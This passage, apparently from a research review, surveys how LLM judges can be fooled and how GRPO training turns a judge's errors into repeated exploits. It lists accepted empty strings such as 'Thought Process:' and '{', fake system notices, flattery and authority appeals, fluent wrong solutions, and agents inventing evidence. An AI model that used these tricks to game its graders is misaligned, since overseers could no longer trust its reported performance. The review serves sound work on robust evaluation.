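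The table gives these rates in percent, averaged over the ten strings. GSM8K contains school word problems, and AIME contains competition problems. The last column shows the highest rate for any one string on any one benchmark.

| Judge | GSM8K | AIME | All five benchmarks | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
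| GPT-4o | 21.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 8.5 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.4 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

A judge's error rate on one set of questions is a poor guide to its error rate on another. OpenAI's o1 accepted empty answers to 17.6% of the school problems and almost none of the competition problems, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. A low average error rate can also hide a serious weakness, because a policy needs only one string that the judge wrongly accepts. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, had one of the lower averages but accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to 87% of the AIME problems.

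A list of banned strings would not have solved the problem either. When the researchers tried six phrases that resembled the original openers, GPT-4o accepted them on 26% of the GSM8K problems on average.

Zhao and colleagues combined two common ways of making a judge more careful, with mixed results. In chain-of-thought prompting, the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. In majority voting, it gives several verdicts, in this case five per answer, and the most common one counts. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but its rate on GSM8K rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, and the rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Llama-3-8B's rate on the MATH benchmark fell from 85.6% to 42.5%.

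Voting can fail because it reduces a judge's occasional errors but makes its frequent ones more likely. If a judge has a 10% chance of accepting an empty answer on each independent attempt, a majority of five will accept it less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 90%, the majority will accept it more than 99% of the time. But voting can't explain the jump for Qwen2.5-7B, because that judge usually rejected the strings when it answered directly. Writing out the reasoning must have made it more likely to accept them.

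Larger judges did not reliably have lower false-positive rates. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's. The rate rose for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the response they are supposed to check.

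They tested this idea by removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. The false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On the open-ended questions in NaturalReasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation probably fits mathematics better than other subjects. The remedy is also hard to apply to persuasion, because a judge can't assess a message without its context. Whether a letter from the healer is a good reason to open a gate depends on who is asking and what the gatekeeper's orders are.

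Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues started with an existing collection of 160,000 answers, each labelled YES or NO. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the collection's questions and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences typically only describe what the solution will do, so the researchers labelled them all NO. They then checked that the combined 180,000 examples included none of the ten test strings and trained two Qwen models on them.

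The smaller retrained judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted the test strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at most. The larger one averaged 0.8%. Neither lost accuracy on ordinary answers. The smaller judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.90, about the same as for the judge that caused the collapse.

The 20,000 truncated answers account for only part of this improvement. Another team had already trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples alone, which lowered its average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers lowered the average further, to 0.1%, and cut the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The verdicts in the original collection came from Qwen2.5-72B, which had itself readily accepted "Thought Process:". Its verdicts on full-length answers were evidently good enough to train the smaller model to reject empty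 answers more reliably than Qwen2.5-72B did.

These results cover a fixed list of strings, all of which could open a solution, so it is uncertain what a policy would discover if it trained against the new judge for long enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest that others study phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

All the judges in this audit date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models. It is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 would accept the same ten strings. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tested eight open judges, including one from the newer Qwen3 series, on a related weakness and found that error rates differed widely between model families. A low error rate for one new model is therefore poor evidence that another new model would also have a low rate.

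### Persuasive phrases around the same content

An agent in a persuasion game is more likely to raise its score with a phrase that adds nothing to its case than with a colon. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) listed length, references to authority and reports of majority opinion among the features that may sway a model's verdict.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much several phrases of this kind affect a judge's marks. They took up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write a wrong solution to each. A judge marked every solution from 0 to 5. The researchers then added a sentence meant to persuade the judge, without changing the mathematics, and had the judge mark the solution again. They tested seven kinds of appeal on 14 judges and reported the results most fully for four: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

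Each appeal was tested with four judges on six benchmarks, making 24 cases. The table shows in how many cases the appeal raised the average mark, and the average percentage change across all 24 cases and across the six judged by GPT-4o.

| Appeal | What the added sentence claims | Cases raised, of 24 | Average change | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar work before | 22 | +3.2 | +1.7 |
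| Reciprocity | The writer made an effort and hopes for fairness in return | 23 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Identity | A logical model would naturally agree | 20 | +1.8 | about 0 |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | The judge is perceptive enough to see the point | 16 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | −0.7 | −4.5 |
| Pity | The writer did their best in hard circumstances | 7 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

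Hwang and colleagues report somewhat larger effects, such as +3.55% for consistency and +0.89% for pity, because they averaged only the cases where the mark rose. Across all cases, claims of majority support and appeals to pity lowered marks on average. GPT-4o gave lower marks for five of the seven appeals, counting a tiny loss for identity. The study therefore shows that phrases with no mathematical content change a judge's marks, though not always to the writer's benefit.

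The changes were small in absolute terms, since a 3.2% rise on a solution with 3.6 marks is a little over a tenth of a mark. The judges' leniency toward wrong solutions was a bigger problem. Without any appeal, they gave these solutions average marks of about 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5. Some of this leniency was legitimate, because the instructions asked for a single mark covering clarity and completeness as well as correctness. A tenth of a mark can still matter in training, because when the messages in a GRPO group score almost the same, their standard deviation is small and even a slight bonus produces a large advantage.

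Combining appeals had more effect than using one. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the scores it gave by 2.6% for appeals to consistency, 1.4% for appeals to identity and 10.6% for both together.

The problem persisted when the judge compared solutions side by side. The researchers had the same Qwen model compare two solutions, A and B, to each of 100 problems from MATH, in both orders. At first, A won 36% of comparisons, B won 41%, and 23% were ties. After the researchers added an appeal to consistency to A, A won 42%, B won 40.5%, and 17.5% were ties. B won almost as often as before, so the appeal seems to have mainly turned ties into wins for A, though 100 problems are too few to be sure of a six-point change.

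Hwang and colleagues also tried telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. This warning reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but had little effect on appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason first tended to strengthen the effect of persuasion, because the judge often cited the persuasive sentence as a reason for its mark. They tested both prompts with one judge on one benchmark, so other judges might respond differently.

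A judge that can check the facts can still be influenced in this way. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge could use software tools to inspect the work it was scoring. In one example, it confirmed that all 200 rows of data had been moved into a new database and scored the work 0.99. When its prompt also contained false criticism attributed to an expert, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

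An experiment in *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to persuasion games, with a judge that players try to persuade. It uses software that runs a fantasy role-playing game in the style of Dungeons & Dragons. Players type what their characters do, and the judge decides whether the rules and the story allow it. The judge isn't asked to rate persuasiveness, but a player who wants to open a chest from too far away has good reason to argue with it.

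The researchers wrote pleas of 11 kinds for actions that the game forbids. Some used begging, jokes or flattery. Others contained claims that such actions were common in other games, or lies about the rules. The researchers wrote ten pleas of each kind and submitted each one 20 times to each of four models acting as judge, for 200 rulings per kind per model. The judges usually refused. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) allowed the actions much more often than Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion), so the larger model was again no safer.

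Nine experienced players who tried the game were less impressed with the judge's firmness. Six of them said its checks were easy or fairly easy to get around. Some of the actions it let through may not have been mistakes. One of the study's test pleas is that a character is an experienced thief who can open simple locks without tools. The study counts allowing this as an error, but many human game masters would accept it as good role-playing.

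The judge also refused things it should have allowed. It stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because it treated ghosts as non-physical. It advised against letting a female character explore a dungeon alone, but let a male character do so. Both rulings followed assumptions from outside the game.

### Claims the judge already accepts

A judge's assumptions can affect how persuasive it finds an argument, as well as how it interprets the rules. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* using ConvinceQA, a collection of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. The claims include matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful statements about groups of people. Fifteen models rated the persuasiveness of each argument from 1 to 7.

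The simplest test used bare assertions, which are single sentences that give no reason or evidence. A model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. It said the second sentence relied on evidence, though it contains none. Human raters gave both sentences a 1. A judge could also give a 6 or 7 to a bare assertion it agrees with and a 1 or 2 to a well-made argument for the opposite view.

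For harmful claims, the average gap between the denial and the original ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B, both small open models. DeepSeek v3.2, a far larger model, had a gap of 2.5. The largest gap on any kind of claim was 3.4 points, more than half of the scale's six-point range.

Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the judge's instructions, including one that told it to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed with the claim. None of the four removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, and telling the judge to set agreement aside widened it in 35% to 43% of the conditions.

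The judges' written reasoning suggests why instructions helped so little. The researchers read the judges' reasoning for bare assertions they had scored 5 or more. In 88% of these cases, the judge noted that the sentence offered no evidence, which should have kept the rating low, but still justified a high rating, usually on the grounds that the claim was generally accepted. In 11%, the judge appealed to an unspecified expert consensus, and in 1% it cited particular studies or institutions that the sentence never mentioned.

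A judge may be right to find true claims more persuasive than false ones, so the researchers separated belief from truth by inventing a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom no facts exist. They trained a copy of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on 1,002 documents praising him. Its persuasiveness rating for the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training a second copy on 836 critical documents moved ratings the other way.

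This is good evidence that training a model to accept a claim can change how persuasive it rates the claim, regardless of the claim's accuracy. However, the five- and six-point jumps are the extreme cases. The average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points, and the training was intensive, with the models going through the documents 40 times in one case and 500 in the other.

Ordinary training seems to have a similar effect. The developers of Tulu-3, an open model, released versions from successive stages of its training, so the researchers could measure the gap after each one. For misinformation, the gap was 2.4 points after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 3.3 after preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers, and hardly changed in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

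The same bias appeared when models judged two debate speeches with the same structure, one defending a true position and the other a false one. On harmful topics, Gemma-2-9B scored the true side 2.2 points higher, while OLMo-3-7B scored it 0.4 points higher. Asking OLMo for explicit reasoning raised that difference to 2.9. A game that used such a judge and assigned sides at random would reward some players partly for the side they drew.

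In training, this bias matters most when the persuader can choose what to claim. If every message in a GRPO group argues for the same assigned claim and the judge adds two points to anything that favours it, every score rises equally and the advantages stay the same. A persuader with more freedom could raise its score by replacing the assigned claim with a statement the judge accepts. The traveller at the gate might stop arguing about tonight's delivery and say that nobody should freeze to death, which is true but gives the gatekeeper no reason to believe the medicine is real.

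### Defining an error without a right answer

Zhao and colleagues could count errors because a colon is never the answer to a school problem, and Hwang and colleagues could because a compliment to the grader doesn't correct faulty arithmetic. Neither argument applies to persuasion in general. A compliment might make a real gatekeeper more willing to listen, and if it does, a judge that raises the message's score is scoring it correctly.

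The same difficulty arises in law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies models as aids to legal decisions and concentrates on hard questions, which have no agreed answer to test a decision against. A good decision-maker should change its mind when it meets a compelling argument, but not in response to just any argument. A change of mind alone doesn't show whether the argument was compelling or the model was too easily persuaded.

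For persuasion, the available standard is how people respond. Let j(m) be the judge's score for message m, and h(m) the average human reference rating on the same scale. The judge's error on that message is

error(m) = j(m) − h(m)

To measure the error that comes from one cue, such as a compliment, compare the message with and without it:

excess effect = [j(m with cue) − j(m)] − [h(m with cue) − h(m)]

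The second bracket is zero by definition in mathematics grading, since the cue can't make a wrong solution right, but in persuasion it has to be estimated from data. Suppose the traveller adds a compliment to the healer's letter, and the judge's score rises from 4.0 to 4.6. If people's average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.4, most of the judge's response is justified and the excess is 0.2. If people find the compliment suspicious and their rating falls to 3.8, the excess is 0.8. Because the formula uses differences, a judge that scores every letter a fixed amount below people's ratings has no excess effect.

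The pair of sentences about bleach is an unusually clear case. The word "not" raised the judge's rating by 5 points but didn't change people's ratings, so the excess is 5 points.

Measuring a false-positive rate also requires deciding which messages deserve no credit. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives credit to a reply if it earned a delta on ChangeMyView. A model reads the original post and the reply, then predicts whether the reply earned one. The false-positive rate is the share of replies without a delta that the model predicted had earned one. The study also reports the true-positive rate, which is the share of replies with a delta that the model predicted correctly. Both rates are necessary because a model that rejects every reply has a false-positive rate of zero but fails to identify any reply that earned a delta.

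This definition is workable but strict, because each delta depends on one person's reaction. Average ratings from a panel avoid that problem but require a cut-off. For example, if messages rated below 2 out of 5 on average deserve no credit, raising the cut-off to 2.5 would change the false-positive rate. So would using a different panel, or judging messages by what people did afterwards instead of how they rated them.

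Human reference ratings also make an audit much more expensive. In the mathematics study, ten strings and about 18,000 questions gave over 180,000 verdicts for each judge, and nobody had to read them to know which were wrong. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 on a five-point scale, and each reader sees only one version of a message, measuring a cue's effect on people to within 0.2 points with 95% confidence would take about 280 readers per version. Testing ten cues on a single message would take about 3,000 readers.

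Some checks still need very few human raters. A blank message or a lone punctuation mark gives the gatekeeper no reason to open the gate, so a researcher can treat a high score for one as an error. The researcher can also count it as an error if the judge changes its score when two messages swap places. Flattery, appeals to authority and pleas for sympathy need human ratings because they sometimes work on people. A persuader is also likely to produce such phrases without any training.

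## How training turns a judge's error into one repeated behaviour

A policy in training receives only the judge's scores for the messages it generates, not the judge's rubric or reasoning. Each update depends on how those scores compare within a group. A judge may therefore have many flaws that never affect a given policy, because the policy never generates the messages that would trigger them.

### One step of GRPO

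*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to reduce the computing power and memory that training needs. Proximal policy optimization, an established method, trains a second large model to estimate an answer's expected score. GRPO instead estimates it from the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt. As in the gate example, the policy writes the answers and the judge scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek used groups of 64 answers, and the experiments below used eight. The update then makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage.

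The updated policy then answers new prompts, and the cycle repeats. The original method also limits how much a single update can change the policy and penalises drift from the starting model.

Suppose the judge returns only 1 or 0 and accepts a share q of a group of eight. The mean is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so the advantage of an accepted answer is

A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

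If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer's advantage is √6.125, or about 2.47. If it accepts seven, each of them gets √0.125, or about 0.35. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. (This standard deviation divides by seven, one less than the group size. Dividing by eight, as in the earlier gate example and in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), would give 2.65 and 0.38.)

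If a strict gate rejects seven sensible messages and passes one flattering message, the flattering message gets an advantage of 2.47. If a more lenient gate also passes six of the sensible messages, all seven passing messages get an advantage of 0.35.

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) shows that GRPO gives the most total weight to prompts on which about half the answers succeed. In a group of eight, a single accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47, and the seven rejected answers have −0.35 each, which adds up to the same size. Four accepted answers would have 0.94 each, or 3.74 in all. A prompt with one accepted answer therefore does not teach the policy more overall, but the whole positive push goes to that answer.

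This is useful when the one accepted answer is a rare correct solution. Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this gives less weight to questions the policy seldom gets right, even though those questions could be valuable for learning. But the formula uses only the scores, so it reinforces a rare mistake by the judge as strongly as a rare correct solution.

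### How a small lead compounds

A simplified calculation shows how quickly repeated updates add up. Divide all messages into those with a certain phrase and those without it, and suppose the judge gives them average rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. At each step, an idealised update multiplies the probability of each kind by e^(η × reward), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. Rescaling doesn't change their ratio, so the logarithm of the odds grows by a fixed amount per step. If p is the share of messages with the phrase,

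log [p(t) / (1 − p(t))] = log [p(0) / (1 − p(0))] + η × (0.9 − 0.3) × t

With η at 0.1, the log-odds grow by 0.06 per step. They are −3.89 at a share of 2% and +3.89 at a share of 98%, so the phrase's share takes about 130 steps (7.78/0.06) to rise from 2% to 98%.

| Step | Share of messages with the phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 40 | 18% |
| 65 | 50% |
| 90 | 82% |
| 130 | 98% |

With a smaller lead, training reaches the same result more slowly. If the phrase scored only 0.1 more than everything else, it would take about 780 steps.

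*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses an equation of this kind but warns that it simplifies what standard updates do. The main difference is that the idealised update changes every message's probability at every step, whereas a real policy learns only from messages it samples, so a rare phrase has few chances to grow. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which an AI company describes how it trained its first openly released model, gives an equation for GRPO that accounts for this:

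dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

In this equation, L is the log-odds of a behaviour, π is its share of outputs, g is its lead over the alternatives in units of the group's standard deviation, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The factor π(1 − π) is about 0.02 when the share is 2% and 0.25 when it is 50%, so log-odds grow about 13 times faster at the higher share. The behaviour therefore stays rare for a long time and then spreads quickly. Starting at 1% instead of 2% adds only 12 steps in the idealised update, but under this equation it nearly doubles the wait until the behaviour reaches half of all outputs.

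Reflection fitted the constant on one run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, while a simpler forecast, based on the best of several attempts by the starting model, correlated at 0.46. The company also used the starting model to predict which unwanted habits, such as needless formatting, would grow or shrink under a given reward. Judge models supplied many of these rewards, some on a graded scale. These results come from the company's own account of its training, and the 0.79 correlation is for gains in reward, not the spread of particular phrases.

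Research on the overall cost of training against a flawed scorer goes back further. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a large scoring model stand in for people, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and then trained policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. They fitted this curve as

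R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and α and β depend on the scorer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats this as the closest earlier experiment to its own work. But such curves describe how much quality a policy gains or loses, and they don't identify the behaviour behind the loss.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict that behaviour before training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each of the model's answers with the correct one, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program, hidden from the model, recorded which answers were really correct.

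They studied 14 kinds of empty answer. Huang and colleagues had collected 13 of them, including a lone "{", random characters, the word "True", a fake system notice and an unsupported claim that the answer was correct. The fourteenth was the type of opener that Zhao and colleagues' policy had collapsed into producing.

For each judge, Lyu and colleagues measured the false-positive rate of each pattern on 471 problems. They also sampled the starting policy 4,000 times on each set of training problems to find its *propensity*, the rate at which it produced each pattern before training. The product of the two is the *exposure*:

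exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

The policy wrote 256 answers per step (eight for each of 32 prompts). At the start of training, the expected number of rewarded answers per step for a pattern is therefore 256 times the share of answers that contain it, times the rate at which the judge accepts it. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time would receive about 3.1 rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.60). A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time would receive about 1.2. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as more dangerous, but training would reinforce the first more than twice as often.

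Without intervention, the policy produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded one only about every 36 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore made the patterns more frequent before GRPO. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with empty answers that followed the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies and rotated the percentages so that each pattern had a different percentage in each policy. A given judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same across the three, so a difference in outcome between two of these policies under one judge could not come from the judge.

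The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges in total. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and the three starting policies. Nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without seeded patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

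The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. The table also includes two smaller sets of runs, described below, for which Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training.

| Basis of the prediction | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with two seeded patterns (6) | Runs with one pattern blocked (4) |
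|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 right | 6 right | 3 right |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 right | 2 right | 0 right |
| Propensity alone | 2 right | 4 right | 2 right |

The false-positive rate predicted which patterns would be exploited better than it predicted which would spread first. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The figure was 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone and 84.7% for propensity alone. Auditing only the judge would therefore have found most of the risky patterns, but would often have misidentified the first to spread.

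A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier, a judge with extra training in checking answers, scored 97.9%, against 93.3% for the model it was built from. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

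A newer judge could still be easy to fool. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected almost every pattern but accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, so Lyu and colleagues did not train against it.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure roughly halved the wait, and the fitted curve puts the start near step 90 for a pattern that earns 3.1 rewards per step and near step 245 for one that earns 1.2. This fits an equation like Reflection's, in which rare behaviours grow slowly, better than it fits the idealised update. Lyu and colleagues also calculated a waiting time of the kind that constant growth would imply. Its correlation with the actual timing was 0.73, weaker than the −0.84 for exposure, though both figures rest on only 14 cases of exploitation.

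In the main runs, the empty answers had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The six further runs seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that one measure, either the false-positive rate or the propensity, would predict the wrong pattern if used alone, which is why those rows do badly in the table. In one pair, the policy produced a claim of authority ("my advanced algorithms") in about 2.1% of answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The other pattern, a claim that known theorems prove the answer, appeared in about 0.5% of answers, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The claim of authority spread first in both runs with this pair. In all six runs, exploitation began within the predicted window, although about a third sooner than the central estimate.

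### Why exploitation needed hard problems

All 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern became common, even at exposures up to 9.4 rewards per step. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones.

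The judges accepted 14.7% of empty answers on both easy and hard problems, but an accepted answer had a larger advantage on hard problems because fewer of the other answers in its group were accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems, which gave an accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

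A pattern also has to do better than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts it at rate f and accepts the average answer at rate q, its expected advantage each time the policy produces it is roughly

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a phrase that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the result is +0.96 on hard problems, where q is 0.21, and the phrase spreads. On easy problems, where q is 0.64, the result is −0.08 and the phrase slowly disappears, even though the judge makes the error just as often. Multiplying this result by propensity gives a score that separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99.3% of the time. This was slightly better than exposure, mainly because the score ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower.

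Without the division by the standard deviation, an accepted answer would still have had an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and under 0.4 on easy ones, so the effect would have remained. The hard and easy problems came from different sources in different proportions, which weakens the comparison because difficulty was not the only thing that varied.

### Blocked patterns and later takeovers

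Rejecting a phrase that the policy was likely to exploit did not prevent exploitation when Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs on hard problems with one pattern blocked by rule. In two of the repeats, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy exploited a different pattern, the same one as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had spread first in the original run. The policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

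Exposure pointed to the correct replacement in one of those two runs. In the other, it pointed to a fake system notice that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the notice had almost no advantage over an average answer and never spread.

A second pattern may spread after the first. This happened in six runs, including some with a blocked pattern or only two seeded ones, and in every case the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. The second pattern can spread because advantage is measured against the group's mean. When a pattern with a 61% acceptance rate fills nearly the whole group, the mean is also about 0.61, so producing that pattern again brings no advantage on average. A pattern with a 90% acceptance rate is still 0.29 above the mean.

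The second pattern can benefit from that lead only if the policy still produces it. In one run with the claim of authority and the appeal to theorems, the appeal began to rise sharply 20 steps after the claim and had replaced it by the end. In the other run with the same pair, the policy had already stopped producing the appeal, and the claim of authority remained. Propensity therefore matters most early in training, when it determines which pattern earns rewards fastest, and the judge's acceptance rate matters more later.

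### Runs without seeding

The experiments depended on seeding, which limits what they show about ordinary training. The three unseeded runs used the most vulnerable of the four original judges, and the policy exploited none of its flaws in 300 steps. In another unseeded run, against a different vulnerable judge, only five of 76,800 answers were empty. The results show which flaw a policy finds first when it already produces several of the patterns, but not how often a policy begins training in that state.

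The evidence also comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics with reference answers and 14 known patterns. A larger policy might find other patterns. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. Exploitation was more common at higher doses, but the trend was not quite statistically significant after correction (p = 0.056).

Seeding is not always necessary, since Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed onto "Thought Process:" without it. Solutions often begin with such a phrase, so their policy was probably much more likely to produce it on its own than Lyu's policy was to produce a lone "{".

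A judge's error can also spread without producing one repeated phrase. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The judges saw the solution but no reference answer, and nobody had seeded any patterns. When a 3-billion-parameter judge scored the smaller policy, the share of test answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

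These policies had learned to write fluent wrong solutions. In one solution, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step is right except the last, which gives the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it. As a control, Wang ran the same training with actual correctness as the reward, which raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this reward, so its failure to improve under a judge does not by itself show that the judge is bad.

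The growth equations help explain why the outcomes differed. Two outputs with the same average reward stay in the same proportion to each other, even as both become more common relative to the rest. A judge that accepts plausible solutions in general rewards many different wrong answers about equally, whereas a policy narrows onto one phrase only if that phrase scores higher than its other outputs. The smaller policy also got most of its training problems wrong at the start, and the judges already accepted 16% to 45% of its wrong answers, so it did not need a rare pattern to earn undeserved rewards.

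### From verdicts to persuasion scores

Lyu and colleagues tested verdicts on whether an answer was correct, whereas many persuasion games use graded scores. Applying their findings to such games is therefore an inference, though the mathematics of GRPO carries over. With graded scores, the natural counterpart of exposure is

propensity × (average score with the phrase − average score overall) / standard deviation

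Both Reflection's lead g and the expected advantage that Lyu and colleagues calculated have this form. The closest evidence comes from Reflection, which trained its model on conversations, using a judge that chose among five levels of preference. In the first version of this training method, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited the judge.

With graded scores, a tiny error can affect training as much as a large one. Suppose seven messages to the gatekeeper score exactly 3.0 and the eighth, which contains a compliment, scores 3.1. The eighth message's advantage is 2.47. It would also be 2.47 if the message scored 5, because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the gap. Real scores are seldom this close to equal. If the other messages' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, a bonus of 0.1 would add only about 0.12 to the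 advantage on average. The counterpart of a hard problem would be a situation in which all the sensible messages score about equally badly, such as when the gatekeeper has orders to admit nobody after dark. A small undeserved bonus would then determine which message training reinforces.

Persuasive phrases probably need no seeding, because people and models already use them often. Suppose 10% of a policy's messages contain a compliment worth 0.1 points, and 0.5% mention an invented letter worth 1.6 points. Multiplying each frequency by its points and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.8 gives 0.0125 for the compliment and 0.010 for the letter. The compliment would therefore score slightly higher at first, although the judge's error on the letter is 16 times as large.

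Training could then proceed differently from the mathematics runs, where an empty answer replaced the solution, so one pattern could grow only at the expense of the others. A message to the gatekeeper can contain both the compliment and the invented letter. Once every message had the compliment, it would no longer give any message an advantage. The letter would, so training could add it without removing the compliment.

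## What agents have learned when rewarded for persuading a model

The fullest evidence on what a persuader learns from a model listener comes from a simulated courtroom, where trained agents became far more convincing to the listener, largely while inventing evidence. Other studies have trained agents on social conversation, small talk and debate, with rewards less closely tied to persuasion.

### A prosecutor and a model juror

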